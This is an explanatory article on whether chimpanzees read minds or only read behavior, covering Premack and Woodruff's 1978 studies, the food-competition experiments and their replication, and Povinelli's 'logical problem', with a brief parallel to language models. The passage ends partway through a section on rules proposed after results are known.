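# Behavior-reading and mind-reading in chimpanzee research and language model evaluation

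## The question Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing, wanting, knowing and believing, to others and to oneself. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), a report on Sarah, a chimpanzee who watched films of a man facing a problem and chose photographs that showed the solution. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about the title question ever since, and much of the argument is about what could count as evidence. A chimpanzee that correctly predicts what a man will do may have worked out what he wants and knows, or it may only have learned what people do in such situations.

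The same doubt arises when a person in a kitchen glances down at a bone on the floor and a dog takes it before the person has moved. Two explanations fit the dog's behavior. The dog may have represented the person as seeing the bone and wanting to clear it away. That would be mind-reading, or using a theory of mind, which means predicting or explaining behavior by representing another's mental states. Or the dog may have lost bones before, each time after a face turned toward the bone and a hand came down, and now responds to the face alone. That would be behavior-reading, which means predicting behavior from observable cues and learned or innate regularities, without representing any mental state. The regularity in this case, that people reach for what their faces have just turned toward, is a behavior rule, a link between observable circumstances and behavior.

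Behavior-reading can be sophisticated. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, retells a field observation of a female baboon who groomed a male holding an antelope carcass until he lolled back, then snatched the meat and ran. She may have meant to lull him, or she may equally have inferred from long experience that it is fairly safe to snatch food from an animal that is lying down, which is an inference about his posture rather than his mind. For Heyes, an animal is a mind-reader because of what it thinks, regardless of how it came to think it. Suppose a chimpanzee, Al, notices that it is daylight, that another chimpanzee, Bert, has his eyes open, and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers from those conditions the further fact that Bert sees the predator, and takes this to explain why Bert runs. If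 Al is only a behavior-reader, he registers the conditions without inferring that further fact.

Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These programs often answer correctly when asked what a character in a story wrongly believes. They may be using a general model of minds, or only patterns from the many similar stories in their training text.

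### Sarah and the films

Sarah was fourteen years old and had lived in laboratories since infancy. Premack had taught her a simplified visual language, researchers had tested her five days a week for ten years, and she had watched a good deal of commercial television. For the experiment, Premack and Woodruff made four thirty-second films of a man in a cage like hers, trying to get bananas. Each film had a matching photograph of the solution. When the bananas hung from the ceiling, the photograph showed the man stepping onto a box. When they lay outside the cage, beyond his reach, it showed him reaching out with a rod. When a box inside the cage blocked his arm, it showed him pushing the box aside, and when that box was also full of cement blocks, it showed him lifting the blocks out.

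On each trial the trainer played a film, froze its last five seconds, handed Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room so that his behavior could not guide her. She put the photograph she chose in a set place beside the television and rang a bell. The trainer then came back and told her whether she was right.

Sarah saw each film six times and chose correctly on 21 of the 24 trials. She made no mistakes on three of the films, and guessing would produce a perfect score on any one film about once in 64 attempts. All three errors came on the film with the cement blocks, where she was wrong three times in a row and then right three times. Her trainer's feedback could have taught her the answer for that film, but could hardly have taught her the others, which she got right from the start. Most of the chimpanzees that Wolfgang Köhler studied in the 1910s had also failed the problem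 with the blocks. Premack and Woodruff suspected that chimpanzees are so strong that they see little point in unloading a box before moving it.

They then gave Sarah a wider range of problems. She watched a man struggling to get out of a locked cage, a man shivering and kicking a dead heater, a man with an unplugged phonograph, and a man trying to wash a floor with an unconnected hose. She correctly matched each problem with a photograph of its solution: a key, a burning paper cone like those her trainers used to light the heater, a plugged-in cord, and an attached hose. In a harder round, the photographs showed the right object in different states, such as a paper wick that was unlit, burning or burnt out. She made one error in eight choices, mistaking a twisted key for an intact one in a photograph so small that the twist was hard to see.

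### What the choices could mean

Premack and Woodruff called the ability to attribute mental states a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and must be inferred, and because the inferred states can be used to predict what others will do. They did not require the theory to be good or complete. They proposed that Sarah attributed to the man in the first films a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them.

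The most mundane alternative explanation was that Sarah matched pictures, choosing the photograph that looked most like the frozen frame. Premack and Woodruff had guarded against this by putting the same props in all the first films, and nothing in the film of the locked cage looked like a key. Heyes was less sure that explanations like this could be dismissed, because a horizontal stick is prominent both in the last frame of one film and in its solution, and Sarah might have linked the heater with the red and orange of fire. But Heyes granted that no single explanation of this sort covers all the results, and in 1998 still considered them arguably the strongest evidence of theory of mind in any nonhuman primate.

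Association was harder to dismiss. On this reading, Sarah recognized a familiar sequence and supplied its missing end. She had never played a phonograph or washed a floor, but from her cage she had often watched trainers do both. Premack and Woodruff thought association poorly explained responses to unfamiliar sequences, just as it poorly explains how people understand sentences they have never encountered. But they admitted that they could not convincingly rule it out from the first films.

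Sarah may also simply have known how problems get solved. An animal that knows keys open locks can match the key to the locked cage without thinking about the prisoner's mind. To address this, Premack and Woodruff had designed, but not yet run, a test that used a film within a film. Sarah would watch an observer who was himself watching a man in a cage hunt for the right key as a lion crept closer. She would have learned beforehand whether the observer liked the man, and she would have to pick the ending that the observer would choose. Knowing that keys open locks would not help her do this.

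Premack and Woodruff called the remaining alternative explanation empathy. On this account, Sarah understands what the man wants, puts herself in his place, and picks what she would do. Half of their case would still hold, because she attributes a purpose to him, but she attributes no knowledge. If that were all she did, her choices should not depend on who the man was.

To find out, Premack and Woodruff made eight new films of the same kinds of problems. Sarah's favorite trainer, Keith, acted in half of them, and a man they called Bill, for whom she had shown no affection, acted in the other half. Each film came with a "good" photograph of the solution and a "bad" one, in which the rod was too short or the actor had an accident, such as falling over the box or ending up on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. The trainer approved whatever she chose. She picked the good photograph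 all eight times for Keith and two times out of eight for Bill. She may have simply enjoyed certain pictures of Bill, and a follow-up suggested that this partly explained her choices, because three of the seven bad photographs she chose for him had nothing to do with the film. Premack and Woodruff therefore paired bad photographs that she had previously chosen about equally often. In twelve more trials with Bill, she chose a bad ending ten times, and nine of those endings fitted the film.

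This is evidence against empathy, since Sarah was clearly not choosing what she herself would do. Premack and Woodruff leaned toward the natural reading of the Bill results, that she was choosing what she would like to see happen to each man. That also weakens the first experiment, because Keith was the actor in the original banana films too. If she was wishing him well there, her 21 correct choices were not predictions and are weak evidence of what she thought he knew.

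Only one completed test directly examined whether Sarah attributed different knowledge to different people, and it was inconclusive. Sarah watched a woman and a four-year-old girl attempt the same six tasks, and chose between photographs of right and wrong answers for each person. If she expected the child to know less, she should have chosen more wrong answers for the child. She chose five right answers out of six for both. Premack and Woodruff later realized that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

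### Why the commentators asked for a false belief

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints replies alongside its main articles, and three of the most influential replies to Premack and Woodruff came from the philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) supposed for the sake of argument that Sarah was predicting what the man would do, and asked why she could not have done so by "purely behavioural computations". The best answer he could find was that we have reason to credit her with thoughts about beliefs if getting from what she saw to what she predicted would be enormously complicated without such thoughts and fairly simple with them. Premack and Woodruff had ended with a similar point, joking that the ape is not clever enough to be a behaviorist. Bennett could not tell whether this difference in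 complexity held for the films, because he did not know what Sarah had seen in the years before them.

So Bennett proposed changing the question. An experimenter who asks whether Sarah thinks the man knows that heaters need plugging in has to account for everything she has seen of men and heaters. Her evidence about whether he knows that *this* heater is unplugged is much easier to control. Bennett suggested letting her see someone turn the key while the man is looking away, or sneak the box off behind a screen. He also wanted her to show her prediction by acting on it in a joint task where her best move depended on the man's, since nobody could be sure how she understood the photograph task.

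Bennett also disagreed with Premack and Woodruff on a deeper point. They guessed that apes would attribute wants more readily than knowledge, and perhaps wants alone. Bennett thought this impossible if the attributions rest on behavior. We can't predict where a man who wants a banana will go unless we also assume something about where he thinks the banana is. Anyone who expects him to head for the banana has assumed, without noticing, that he knows where it is.

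The assumption goes unnoticed because it is usually correct, so the philosophers wanted a case in which it is wrong. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain the reasoning, which they trace to Dennett and others. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry man is searching for food. An onlooker who expects him to look in the basket may be thinking about his beliefs, or only about where the chocolate is. Both ways of thinking lead to the same prediction unless the man is mistaken about where the chocolate is.

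Dennett's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978) takes an example from a puppet show. In Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett's (2016) account, Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside, while the children in the audience know that she has slipped out and "squeal in anticipatory delight". Dennett was looking for a natural reaction like this, ideally a wordless one.

Developmental psychologists tested children by asking them questions. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a false-belief task, in which the child has to predict what someone will do based on that person's mistaken belief. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 for children with autism, and their version became the standard one. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she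 will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, which requires the child to go by Sally's belief instead of where the chocolate actually is. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, while younger children tend to say the box.

A wrong answer is weak evidence of anything, because the child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds also fail similarly structured puzzles that don't involve beliefs. Two-year-olds already take some account of what others have missed. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, they named a toy on a high shelf and gestured toward it more often when the parent they were asking for help had not seen it put there. Bloom and German gave much more weight to success, and wrote that a chimpanzee who passed a false-belief task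 would be big news.

A child or a chimpanzee could pass by picking the basket without thinking about belief, just by following the rule that people search where they last saw a thing. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later extended this objection to most tests of this kind. For a long time it hardly mattered for chimpanzees. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the thirty years since Sarah's films and found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. In those years, researchers were divided over results on a simpler question, whether a chimpanzee knows what another can see.

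## What chimpanzees do when others can or cannot see

A chimpanzee who acts differently when a rival can see a banana could be tracking any of three things: where the rival's eyes and head point, whether anything blocks the line between those eyes and the banana, or the further fact that the rival sees the banana. Only the first two are observable.

The three usually occur together, so researchers have to create situations that separate them. Gaze following, or looking where someone else is looking, shows how much an animal can do with observable facts. Chimpanzees follow another's gaze to places behind themselves. They ignore distracting objects along the way, move to see behind a barrier, and look back at the gazer if they find nothing. An animal that merely copied others' head turns would not do all this, so chimpanzees probably track a line from the face to some object. They may do so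 only because such lines tend to lead to interesting things. They also make surprisingly little use of the skill. *Cues that chimpanzees do and do not use to find hidden objects* (Call, Agnetta and Tomasello, 2000) found that very few chimpanzees reliably used gaze to find hidden food.

### Begging from people who could not see

The best-known negative results come from *What young chimpanzees know about seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996), which reports fifteen studies with chimpanzees and preschool children. A chimpanzee could beg for food by gesturing to either of two familiar people, only one of whom could see the gesture. In one pair, one person faced the chimpanzee and the other had her back turned. In another, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore it over her mouth. In a third, one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket on her shoulder.

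The chimpanzees begged from the person facing them rather than the one with her back turned. But when both people faced them and one had her eyes covered, they were as likely to beg from one as the other. Povinelli and Eddy had given them buckets and blindfolds to handle, so they had already had a chance to learn what it is like to have their own eyes covered.

Chimpanzees would produce this pattern if they begged from whoever's body faced them. Turning around changes a person's outline as well as what they can see, whereas moving a blindfold from mouth to eyes blocks their sight but changes little else. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that they had "little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental state".

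Practice made success harder to interpret. The philosopher Marta Halina points out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015) that the chimpanzees needed hundreds of training trials just to learn that they had to choose between two people. In an earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees came to ask for food more often from a person who had watched someone hide it than from a person who had not. But this preference took scores of trials to develop, with feedback after each one, and a second group of chimpanzees did not show it. Such feedback can teach an animal which visible feature predicts a reward, regardless of what the animal understands about seeing.

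For the rest of the 1990s, most comparative psychologists, including Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, doubted that chimpanzees understood what others see. Povinelli and Eddy's procedure later turned out to explain part of their chimpanzees' failure. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, working with Call and Tomasello, tested chimpanzees with one person at a time and compared how much they gestured from trial to trial, so the animals needed no training. These chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether the person could see than Povinelli and Eddy's had been, but less sensitive to the eyes than human infants are.

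### Competing for hidden food

Field observers had long described chimpanzees who seemed to know more than the begging results suggested. Jane Goodall saw one who had spotted fruit in a tree but would not fetch it or look at it until the others had left. Frans de Waal saw chimpanzees cover their fearful grimaces with their hands. Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello thought motives explained the difference. Chimpanzees compete for any food that one animal can keep to itself, and most of them probably never have anyone helpfully point out such food to them. A begging test requires a chimpanzee to understand a helpful human, so a chimpanzee that knows who can see may still fail because the helpfulness makes no sense to it.

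Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, therefore had chimpanzees compete for food with conspecifics (members of their own species). A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited in rooms on either side of a third room. Their doors were raised slightly, so each could watch a person put two pieces of food in the middle room and could see the other chimpanzee watching. Then the doors opened fully. Dominants took almost all the food that they could see and easily reach. In the most important arrangement, one piece lay in the open and the other on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant could not see it. The nine subordinates, tested in 27 pairings, went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one.

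A preference for hidden food does not by itself show that an animal knows what its rival can see. *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Addessi and colleagues, 2003) found the same preference in capuchins. An animal could also reach the hidden piece just by watching which way its rival goes and heading for the other one. To prevent this, Hare's team let the subordinate chimpanzee out slightly early. On some trials they also kept the dominant's door closed while the subordinate chose, so that she had no rival to watch.

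That experiment was about what a rival can see now. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, asked whether a subordinate also takes into account what the rival saw a little earlier. This time the experimenter used a single piece of fruit and two cloth bags as barriers. The fruit always went on the subordinate's side of one of the bags, and the subordinate always watched it go there. What the dominant saw varied:

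| Condition | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing, because her door was closed |
| Control for uninformed | The experimenter hiding the fruit |
| Misinformed | The first hiding, but not the later move to the other bag |
| Control for misinformed | Both the hiding and the move |

In every condition, the experimenters then closed the dominant's door and kept it closed until the subordinate had put a hand on the floor of the middle cage. The subordinate therefore faced the same scene whenever she chose: two bags, one piece of fruit and a closed door. Any difference in her behavior between conditions had to come from something she remembered.

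Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings of 16 trials each. In both comparisons, eight of the nine got more of the fruit when the dominant did not know where it was, and the ninth showed no difference. When the dominant did know, some subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full thirty seconds allowed, staring across at the closed door. The subordinates' results did not change over the four sessions, so they were probably not learning how to respond during the experiment. Dominants almost always came for the food whatever they had seen, so the subordinates had not learned that uninformed dominants compete less.

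Hare and colleagues considered whether a dominant who watches the hiding frightens the subordinate. That could explain the result in the uninformed condition, where the subordinate never saw her rival at the door. It does not easily explain the misinformed condition, since the dominant watched the first hiding there too. The dominant might instead frighten others away from the particular spot she stares at, as if claiming it. The 2000 study checked this by letting the dominant see a piece of food that the subordinate could not, then releasing the subordinate to choose a side. If the dominant's behavior had indicated where the food was, the subordinate should have approached or avoided that side, but she chose at random.

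A second experiment in 2001 changed only the rival's identity. One dominant chimpanzee watched the fruit being hidden, and during a ninety-second delay the experimenters sometimes replaced her with another who had been elsewhere. They showed the subordinate which rival she now faced, then closed the door again. Of the eight subordinates, seven got more fruit against the newcomer and one did equally well against both. The hiding had looked exactly the same in both cases, so the subordinates had kept track of which dominant was there, rather than responding only to the sequence of doors and food.

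In a third experiment, the experimenter hid two pieces of food and let the dominant see where only one of them was. Subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues blamed the setup, because many dominants had begun following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached. They did this on about a third of trials, and when a dominant does this, it makes no difference which piece the dominant has seen. The researchers also thought that keeping track of two pieces might overload a chimpanzee's memory. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers had predicted a preference and proposed these explanations only after failing to find one.

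Hare and colleagues claimed less than their title might suggest. They proposed that a chimpanzee notices what its rival can see while food is being hidden, and later "rewinds the tape" and acts as though the rival were looking at that scene now. The chimpanzee could then know that a rival has missed something without understanding how things look from the rival's position or that the rival might have a false belief.

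Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, saw no need for even that much. A subordinate could follow the behavior rule that a dominant who was present and facing the food will go for it, and that one who was absent probably won't. In the swap experiment, she would only need to remember which rival was facing the food. Povinelli and Vonk also disputed the argument for using competition. In their view, success in competing for food reveals the least about mind-reading, because that is where evolution and experience are most likely to have given chimpanzees good behavior rules. If they are right, a natural task makes it easier for an animal to show what it can do, but harder for researchers to tell how it does it.

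### The replication that failed

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, questioned whether the 2000 results were solid, mainly because of how the subordinate's choice was measured. A dominant who enters the room takes the food she can see, which leaves the hidden piece for the subordinate. The subordinate will therefore tend to end up with the hidden piece even if she has no preference, so only the piece she goes for first, before the dominant enters, is evidence of what she knows. Hare's team had recorded that first choice, but they did it by agreeing among themselves which way the subordinate seemed to be heading when she was about halfway to the food, and they had no video for others to check. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli filmed their trials and scored the first piece the subordinate reached for or touched.

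Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tested seven chimpanzees, six of whom served as subordinates. In the basic barrier test, the subordinates got the hidden piece more often than the visible one, as in the original study, but they did not reach for it first more often than chance. In 8 of the 19 pairs the subordinate favored the visible piece, in 4 she favored the hidden one, and in 7 she favored neither. The researchers then tried to make the test easier. In one version they trained the rivals not to expect food behind every barrier, and in another they had the subordinate reach through a hole in a door that separated her from her rival. The first change produced a slight, unreliable tendency toward the hidden food, and the second produced none.

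They also tested an alternative explanation, which they called peripheral feeding. Subordinate chimpanzees get used to eating along walls and beside objects while dominants take the food in the open. A subordinate with this habit would choose the food behind a barrier because it is next to a barrier, regardless of what anyone can see. In some trials, the researchers turned the barrier sideways, leaving the food beside it but in full view of the rival. The subordinates' preference for that food should have disappeared if they cared about what the rival could see, but stayed as strong as before if they just liked feeding beside objects.

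The result did not clearly favor either explanation. Five of the six subordinates tended to prefer the food beside the sideways barrier and four the food behind the fully blocking one, but none of these preferences was statistically reliable, and the strongest faded when the experiment was repeated. In a last experiment with a single piece of food, the subordinates were about equally quick to take it whether or not the barrier hid it from the rival. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that their chimpanzees were using a mixture of social strategies, and that the results could be explained without assuming that the chimpanzees understood seeing.

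This seriously weakens any argument that relies on how much hidden food subordinates end up with. It weakens the 2001 experiments less, because there the fruit lay behind a bag in every condition. As Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli acknowledged, a liking for food beside objects cannot explain why the subordinates acted differently between conditions. The replication also tested only six animals, which could easily be too few to reveal a modest preference. Its testing area was smaller than the original's, and the two pieces of food were closer together, at only 1.25 meters, partly because an early draft from Hare's team gave the wrong distance.

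In 2007 Call and Tomasello's group in Leipzig replied with new experiments on different chimpanzees. When the barriers were two meters apart, at the far sides of the cage, subordinates again preferred the piece of food their rivals could not see. The preference depended on the layout, which the researchers thought affected how intense the competition was. For example, a subordinate who has a fair chance of getting both pieces has little reason to care which one her rival has seen. In Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's experiments, subordinates got both pieces in 18 percent of trials.

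The reply restored the finding, but only for some layouts, which makes the preference easier to miss and harder to refute. Surprisingly, when the experimenter put food down noisily behind one bucket and silently behind another, the same chimpanzees did not avoid the noisy one, although the dominant chimpanzee could have heard where the food was. They could use the noise to find food when they were alone.

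### How the case for understanding was built

By 2008 the argument no longer depended on any single experiment. Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, listed sixteen kinds of result on perception and knowledge, and regarded gaze following as the weakest evidence and food competition as the strongest. In some of the newer experiments, the rival was a person in a booth who would pull the food away if she noticed the chimpanzee reaching for it. Chimpanzees approached from the side where a barrier blocked her view. When her head was down and she could only listen, they reached through a door that opened silently instead of one they had learned was noisy. They did so from the first trials, so they had little chance to learn this during the experiment. Their preference for the silent door is in some tension with the Leipzig chimpanzees' indifference to noisy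 food. In the Leipzig study, though, the experimenter had made the noise, and a chimpanzee may have learned what follows from its own noises without understanding hearing in general.

Another experiment, by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), closely resembled the failed 2001 test with two pieces of food. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing, and the one that went second had to account for a choice it had not seen. It acted as if its rival had already taken the piece the rival had watched someone hide.

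Call and Tomasello also listed ten kinds of result on goals. Chimpanzees waited longer for a person who was trying and failing to give them food than for one who was unwilling to, although the two behaved similarly. When someone stole their food and passed it on, they retaliated against the thief and left the recipient alone. Six chimpanzees raised by humans watched a person turn on a light with his head or foot. They often copied him when his hands were free, but mostly used their own hands when his were full. Call and Tomasello thought this last result was especially hard to explain with behavior rules, because an observer with a rule for predicting what someone will do would still not know which parts of his action are worth copying.

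They concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but not their false beliefs. They granted that a skeptic could invent a behavior rule to explain each experiment, but argued that almost every experiment would need a different rule, and that there was no evidence the animals had ever had the experiences needed to learn these rules. They added that many of the experiments copied studies of infants, so anyone who explains the chimpanzees' behavior this way should explain the infants' behavior the same way. This demand for consistency is fair, but it gives no reason to credit either group with mind-reading, because a skeptic can accept it and doubt both.

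Halina describes the reasoning behind this conclusion in terms of two methods set out by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In the method of difference, the experimenter changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and looks for a change in the result. Here the experimenter tries to change only whether the rival sees the food. But changing what the rival sees always changes something observable too, such as the angle of her head or the position of a door, and the chimpanzee may be responding to that.

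The method of agreement is meant to address this problem. The experimenter keeps the supposed cause the same while changing everything around it. A rival may fail to see food because her back is turned, because a barrier is in the way, or because her door was closed when someone hid it. If chimpanzees treat all these cases alike, and the cases have nothing else in common, then the best explanation is that they are responding to the fact that she did not see. Call and Tomasello therefore gave more weight to a variety of experiments than to many repetitions of one. By the same reasoning, each case that chimpanzees treat differently, such as the bucket over the head, suggests that they are using something narrower than seeing. Most of the food-competition results came from Call, Tomasello and their collaborators, so there was less independent confirmation than the length of their list suggests.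 Povinelli and Vonk go further and hold that no experiment of this kind could settle the question.

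## The argument that behavior alone cannot settle the matter

In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) recalls giving a lecture in Boston on his experiments with chimpanzees. Afterward, a philosopher suggested to him that even if the chimpanzees had done everything Povinelli would expect of a human, this would not have shown that they had a theory of mind. Povinelli had no reply. He and Vonk later decided that the philosopher was right, and that the objection applied to Povinelli's own experiments as much as to Hare's.

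Bennett, Dennett and Harman each raised a form of this argument in 1978, according to a review of Robert Lurz's *Mindreading Animals* (2011) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Povinelli and Vonk made it into a general argument in 2003 and 2004. In 2007 Derek Penn and Povinelli used it to deny that there was any evidence of mind-reading in nonhuman animals. Lurz, a philosopher, then gave it a more exact form under the name "the logical problem".

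### The premises

In *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind*, Povinelli and Vonk (2004) credit chimpanzees with a good deal of intelligence. A chimpanzee that sees others purse their lips and bristle can form a general category, the threat display, and learn that charging and hitting tend to follow. The paper compares two systems that such an animal might have. One represents only behavior and uses its regularities to predict what others will do. The other does this and also reasons about mental states. A mind-reader still needs the categories of behavior, because they are its only basis for inferring what another animal sees or wants.

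The argument can then go in five steps:

1. No animal can observe another's mental states, so a mind-reader has to infer them from observable cues.
2. For every such inference, there is a possible behavior rule that leads from the same cues straight to the same prediction.
3. In a test, an animal that follows this rule will therefore act just as the mind-reader does.
4. A result favors one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different results.
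5. So tests of this kind cannot favor mind-reading over the rule.

"Tests of this kind" are those in which an animal must predict another's behavior from cues it could already have linked to that behavior through experience or evolution. This covers almost everything in Call and Tomasello's list. In a 2004 passage that Halina quotes, Povinelli and Vonk wrote that such results "cannot add a single bit of evidence in unique support" of mind-reading.

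Even if behavior alone cannot show whether chimpanzees read minds, they might still do so. Povinelli and Vonk proposed the reinterpretation hypothesis to explain how chimpanzees could look as if they read minds without doing so. On this account, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was already good at predicting behavior, and humans later evolved a further system that interprets the same behavior in terms of mental states. The two species would still behave in very similar ways, and humans would be unable to watch a chimpanzee without seeing it as a mind-reader. The hypothesis is coherent, but Povinelli and Vonk gave little reason to think it more likely than the alternative, that the common ancestor could already read minds to some degree.

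### Building the rival for the hidden food

Michael Roche's *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* sets out Lurz's method for constructing the behavior-reading rule that the argument needs. According to a mind-reading hypothesis, the animal attributes a mental state because of certain things it observes, and it expects anyone in that state to behave in a certain way. Removing the mental state and connecting the observations directly to the behavior gives the complementary behavior-reading hypothesis. The logical problem is to design a test on which the two hypotheses predict different results.

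For the subordinate chimpanzee choosing between a piece of food in the open and one behind a barrier, the recipe gives this:

| | Mind-reading hypothesis | Complementary behavior-reading hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What she observes | The dominant's eyes are open, and nothing stands between them and the food in the open | The same |
| What she infers about the dominant's mind | The dominant sees that food | Nothing |
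| What she expects of dominants | They go for food they see | They go for food in their line of gaze |
| What she does | Heads for the hidden food | Heads for the hidden food |

A line of gaze is a spatial relation between an animal's eyes and an object. A chimpanzee could detect it without understanding that the other animal is aware of anything. Line of gaze also differs from seeing, as Lurz points out in his reply to Halina, because people fail to see many things in their line of gaze, such as dust, glass doors and white dots on a white background. But the food in Hare's experiment was easy to see, so a subordinate who tracked the dominant's line of gaze would have made the same choices as one who tracked what the dominant saw.

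The 2001 experiments need a more careful rule, because in them the subordinate had to take account of the past. In his lecture slides *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill tried to state precisely Povinelli and Vonk's rule about who was present and facing the food. He found that it fails for the misinformed dominant, who was also facing the food when it was first hidden. The rule therefore has to refer to the moment when the food reached its present place, which is how Povinelli and Vonk had worded it when they discussed the misinformed condition.

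With this correction, the rule fits the results. Butterfill notes that it would still need exceptions. A dominant might go for food she had never seen if it was smelly, or if it lay where she had recently found some. These exceptions do not favor either hypothesis, since a mind-reader would also need to know about smells and habits, but they do show that calling a behavior rule "simple" can be misleading.

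### Why better controls do not help

Experimenters routinely address alternative explanations, usually by adding a control condition. Lurz counts at least seven behavior rules that the food-competition experiments tested and, in his view, refuted, including rules about intimidating stares and eating beside objects.

Each of these rules uses a cue that a mind-reader could ignore. An experimenter can therefore remove the cue or hold it constant while still varying what the rival sees. If the subordinate keeps choosing the same way, she was not using that cue. Lurz calls rules like these minimal behavior-reading hypotheses, and they are not part of the logical problem.

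A complementary hypothesis, by contrast, uses a cue that the mind-reader also depends on. Suppose an experimenter somehow stopped the subordinate from detecting whether anything stood between the dominant's eyes and the food. Neither the line-of-gaze rule nor a perfect understanding of seeing would then help her. As Povinelli argues, even an animal already known to be a mind-reader would fail such a test. Povinelli and Vonk predicted that in experiments of this kind "control will chase control with no end in sight".

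### From no evidence to evidence of absence

Penn and Povinelli wrote in 2007 that to show an animal has a theory of mind, a researcher must first falsify the "null hypothesis" that the animal is using only its own perceptions and memories of observable things. They found no experiment that did so. They went further and concluded that the available evidence suggests that chimpanzees, crows and all other nonhuman animals reason only about what they can observe.

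The logical problem supports only suspending judgment about whether animals read minds. If mind-reading and its complementary rule predict the same results, those results cannot favor either one. A skeptic who denies that animals read minds therefore needs some other reason to prefer behavior-reading. In her comment on Halina, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich suggests that skeptics find this reason in simplicity and treat behavior-reading as the default until someone disproves it. Povinelli and Vonk made the related point that a mind-reader also has to represent behavior, so anyone who credits an animal with mind-reading credits it with two abilities where one would be enough. Whether simplicity can justify this preference is also the question behind Lloyd Morgan's canon, an old rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do.

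Penn and Povinelli also argued from experiment. They held that an animal's whole pattern of successes and failures could reveal how it was solving a task. The begging results, for instance, fit a rule about bodies and faces better than they fit an understanding of seeing. The argument is legitimate, but it depends on those particular failures, and chimpanzees did better in Kaminski's later tests. It also has no bearing on whether success could ever count as evidence.

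### Are the premises true?

Roche questions whether mind-readers rely only on observable cues about others, since people sometimes also rely on their own experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the lines are equal still sees them as unequal, and can use that experience to help predict that a newcomer will call them unequal. This kind of inference has encouraged several researchers to design tests in which an animal must draw on its own experience of seeing. But Roche shows that a skeptic could still explain success on these tests without mind-reading. The animal might notice how things look to itself and have learned that others act accordingly, without attributing an experience to them.

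A more common objection is that behavior rules are too easy to propose, since showing that a rule is possible is easier than showing that a chimpanzee has it. Skeptics reply that anyone who knows that a clear line of gaze leads to seeing, and that seeing leads to taking the food, also knows that a clear line of gaze leads to taking the food. Explaining how an animal came to know the rule should therefore be no harder than explaining how it came to read minds. This is true of a mind-reader, which can infer the rule from the other two pieces of knowledge, but an animal that does not read minds has to acquire the rule another way. Povinelli answers that a chimpanzee has spent its life watching others look at things and then act, and that evolved tendencies help it. This is quite plausible for line of gaze, but less obviously so for a rule about who was present when food reached its current place.

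Call, Tomasello and their colleagues made a similar objection in 2004 about their experiment with unwilling and unable people. They wrote that past experience could explain the results only if the chimpanzees had a separate learning history for each of five conditions, some of which were new to them. Povinelli thinks this underestimates learning, because a chimpanzee that has learned to crack a pecan can apply what it learned to a walnut. When he lectured on the food-competition experiments in Salzburg, Tomasello interrupted to say that the chimpanzees had never seen the small transparent barriers before. Povinelli thought this didn't matter, because general categories of behavior apply to new objects.

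Povinelli also sees a problem with any appeal to novelty. A test must be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet unfamiliar enough that no rule it already has will work, and nobody has a principled way of measuring either. That is a fair criticism of how researchers have used the word "novel". But his reply relies on rules, and the more varied the situations a single rule has to cover, the more abstract it must be and the harder it is to say how it differs from a concept of seeing.

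### Rules written after the result

Critics also say that skeptics choose their rules only after they know what the animals did. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers wrote that the behavior-rule account can "predict" new findings only "after they are discovered". In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina, who quotes this line, compares the practice to shooting at a board, painting a target around the holes and claiming to be a good shot.

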